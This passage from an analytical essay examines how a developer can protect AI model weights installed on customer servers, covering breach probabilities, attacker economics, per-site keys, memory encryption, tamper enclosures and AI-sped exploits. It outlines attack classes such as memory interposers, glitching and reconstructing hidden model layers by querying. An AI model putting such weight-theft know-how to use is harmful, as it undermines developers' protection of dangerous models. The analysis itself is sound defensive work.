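An attacker who copies the weights from one site has the whole model, so the developer needs to know the chance that at least one site is breached. If each of *n* sites has a yearly breach probability *p* and the sites are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

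If each of 20 sites has a 2% chance of a theft in the first year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is an assumption, since nobody has published a rate for such thefts.

| Yearly risk per site | 5 sites, one year | 20 sites, one year | 20 sites, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 45% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33% | 70% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
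| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.8% |

To keep the total risk for 20 sites below 5% a year, the developer would have to reduce each site's risk to about 0.26% a year, or one breach in about 390 years of operation.

Risk also varies by site. If 19 sites each have a 1% risk of compromise and one has a 10% risk, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 26%. Dropping the riskiest customer lowers it to 17%. To get the same result while keeping that customer, the developer would have to cut the risk at each of the other 19 sites from 1% to about 0.45%. Choosing customers carefully can therefore greatly reduce the overall risk, an option console makers never had.

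The sites are not really independent, because they use the same chips and software. If the entire 2% risk came from a single flaw that would open all the sites at once, the chance of at least one breach would be 2%, not 33%. If the risk per site is 2%, the true chance probably lies between those two figures. A shared flaw is worse in another way, because several thieves could have the model before the developer learns of any theft.

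The yearly rate of 0.27 for public breaks measures how quickly someone publishes an attack on a type of product. Attacks on current server chips are already public, so the remaining uncertainty is whether a customer will use one. The rate is more relevant to a future chip that fixes today's flaws. If that chip were as durable as the protections in the record, there would be about a 74% chance of a public break within five years of its launch, and about a 40% chance of a permanent one. A developer that installs servers with a five-year life should therefore plan for a break while they are still in use.

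### What an attack has to be worth

An attack pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. If *V* is the value of the copy, *p* the chance of success, *C* the cost of trying, *d* the chance of getting caught and *F* the loss that follows, the attacker breaks even when

pV = C + dF, or V = (C + dF) / p.

Suppose an attempt costs $500,000, nearly all of it salaries, and succeeds half the time. A customer who gets caught loses $100 million in damages and lost business. These figures are made up, but they show that the loss from getting caught matters most.

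| Chance of getting caught | The copy must be worth at least |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1 million |
| 1% | $3 million |
| 10% | $21 million |
| 50% | $101 million |

With a 10% chance of getting caught, making the attack ten times more expensive raises the threshold only from $21 million to $30 million. Raising the chance of getting caught to 50% instead raises the threshold from $21 million to $101 million. For a company with something to lose, detection is a stronger deterrent than hardware that makes the attack more expensive. The $1 million row applies to a government that expects no punishment, because the cost of the attack is its only deterrent.

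The value of the copy falls over time. If a copy is worth $40 million at release and loses half its value every six months, it drops below the $21 million threshold after about half a year, and below $1 million after about two years and eight months. This model would therefore need more than two years of protection against the government. How fast the value actually falls depends mostly on how soon someone publishes an equally good open-weight model.

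The calculation leaves out the harm to other people. A model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons remains dangerous even when a better one exists. The danger falls only when attackers can get the same help elsewhere or their targets have defended themselves against it, so a developer should not base its protection of such a model on commercial value.

### A separate key for each site

A developer can encrypt the weights differently for each customer, so that a key stolen from one does not decrypt another's copy. Microsoft made the same change between the first Xbox and the Xbox 360. Encrypting per customer takes little effort, and a developer has no good reason to leave it out.

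Every site decrypts the same model, just as every Widevine phone decrypts the same film, so a thief who extracts the weights from one site has the model used at all of them. The developer might make small changes to each customer's weights to trace a leaked copy, much as van Schaik and colleagues suggested for groups of Blu-ray customers. That would make a thief more likely to be caught, but only if the copy turned up somewhere, and the thief might be able to remove the mark by training the model a little more.

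### Approved machines only

With *TEE Anchor*, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The developer's broker accepts a statement only if the processor has such a certificate. The organisation can withdraw its approval of a machine without waiting for the chip maker. *TEE Anchor* adds about five milliseconds to a check on Intel servers.

Checking processor identifiers against a list of approved machines stops an outsider from getting the model by buying a server, extracting its attestation key and pretending to be an approved site. Even a forged attestation statement contains the identifier of the processor whose key signed it, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that identifier.

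The design does not consider an attacker with physical access to an approved machine, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping such people out. On customer premises, that organisation is either the customer or a developer that has approved a machine it can't watch. HDCP's record is consistent with this exclusion. The signed certificates in version 2 stopped outsiders from making up identities for televisions, but they could not stop anyone from opening a television that had a valid certificate.

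### Memory encryption that changes with every write

Processors could change the ciphertext at every write and check for altered data, as SGX on home PCs did for a small part of memory. *TEE Anchor* reports that Intel dropped that version of SGX partly because it was slow, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic in 2026.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the memory. The Xbox 360 used 2 bytes of checksum for every 128 bytes of memory. At that ratio, a server with 1 terabyte of memory would need 16 gigabytes of checksums, far more than fits inside a processor. The processor would have to keep most of them in ordinary memory and protect them too, which would add steps to every memory access.

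New chips with these features would stop the interposer attacks of 2025 and force attackers to use more expensive methods, but they would not stop glitching. The Xbox 360's encrypted memory did not stop the reset glitch, and the first attack on AMD's Milan chips disturbed the security processor without touching the memory. A developer should ask for better memory encryption but not rely on it for the life of the server.

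### Enclosures that erase the key

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the server with sensors and erases the server's keys when somebody opens the enclosure. None of the twelve protections in the record had one, so the evidence is indirect. Anderson and Kuhn's examples are discouraging: a visiting engineer could defeat the banks' security module, and a smartcard sensor went unused because of false alarms.

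A server is harder to seal than a smartcard because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and someone has to replace the parts that fail. But a false alarm would do less harm than it did on a smartcard, because the encrypted weights stay on the disk and the developer can send the key again. The customer would have an outage and perhaps need a visit, but the product wouldn't be destroyed.

The enclosure would also have to cover the processor, its memory and the connections to the GPUs. A box around the GPUs alone wouldn't stop the interposer attack, which used the processor's statement to get the key. I expect enclosures to be worth testing for a high-value model because they make an attack both harder and more likely to be detected, but there's no public record of how long one has protected a server from its owner.

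### Servers that the customer does not operate

The attack in TEE.fail required both access to the memory modules and control of the operating system. In an AWS AI Factory, the customer owns the building but AWS runs the software, so a customer who fitted an interposer would still need another flaw to make the right data pass through it.

Console owners also held the hardware but not the software, and that separation delayed attackers without stopping them. A supplier that operates servers can detect trouble better than a console maker could. AWS keeps a management link to its servers, so it can see when one loses contact, and its technicians can look inside. Customers who insist on cutting every outside connection would remove much of that advantage.

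The physical arrangements matter more than the contract. A site is close to a small public cloud if only the supplier's staff can open its locked and monitored cage, but it is still customer premises if the customer's guards have the keys at night.

### Older models and partial models

A developer could reduce its loss from a theft by installing only models that competitors have nearly matched. By the calculation above, waiting a year would cut the value of a stolen copy by three quarters. This remedy doesn't depend on a chip staying secure, so the history of broken hardware isn't evidence against it.

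The sellers have not chosen to delay on-premises releases. According to DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026), new Claude models will reach AI Factories when they reach AWS's regions. The exception is the Fable models, whose availability varies by region. Customers would probably resist a long delay, because an older closed model would have to compete with open-weight models that they can install without these restrictions.

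Another proposal protects only part of the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, kept a few of these in secure hardware and left the rest open for customers to adapt. To test this, they simulated an attacker who knows the open layers, queries the model and trains replacements for the hidden layers on about 51,000 examples. When only the output layer was hidden, the attacker reproduced nearly everything the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could do in six areas. Hiding the two layers nearest the input worked about as well as hiding the whole model.

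The group wanted to avoid the slowdown from running a complete model inside a TEE, but that slowdown now appears to be small, judging by Nvidia's speed measurements. The method also doesn't help against a physical attack, because the hidden layers are in the same kind of hardware and an attacker who gets the key gets them too. The developer could keep those layers on its own servers, but then data derived from the customer's prompts would leave the site, which many of these customers cannot allow.

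### AI and the price of an exploit

Most of the evidence on how long protections lasted comes from a time when people searched for flaws by hand. In *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, Hawking (2026) noticed that PlayStation 5 exploits were catching up with recent software and wondered whether AI coding assistants were responsible, but said nobody could know without asking the hackers. Interest in *Grand Theft Auto VI* could also explain the acceleration.

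The PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw and the Switch 2 jailbreak are better evidence because the hackers had AI help. But these are a handful of successes reported by the people involved. Nobody has published how much time or money such an exploit took with and without AI, or counted the failed attempts.

Seven of the twelve public breaks came from flaws in software or in a protocol, where AI can read code and test ideas quickly. By a rough calculation, if AI doubled the rate of those breaks and did not change the rate of the others, the overall yearly rate would rise from 0.27 to 0.43, and the average time to a break would fall from 3.7 years to 2.3. The doubling is an assumption, and makers can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, which would offset some of the increase.

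AI should help less with permanent breaks. Five of the seven required work on a circuit board, and the other two, HDCP 1 and the PlayStation 3, relied on arithmetic that exploited badly designed keys or signatures. AI can write the program that times a glitch and sort through the recordings, but it can't make a console restart faster, and Gaasedelen needed at least 100,000 restarts to search for his timings.

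Shen and Qin's software attack on AMD's Milan chips is the more worrying case because they started from a bulletin that gave no technical details. AI could speed up the work of turning such a bulletin into a working attack, and AMD cannot change the boot ROM in chips it has already sold. A developer that relies on servers with these chips would have less time between a vague warning and a usable attack, and the encrypted weights would already be on the customer's disks.
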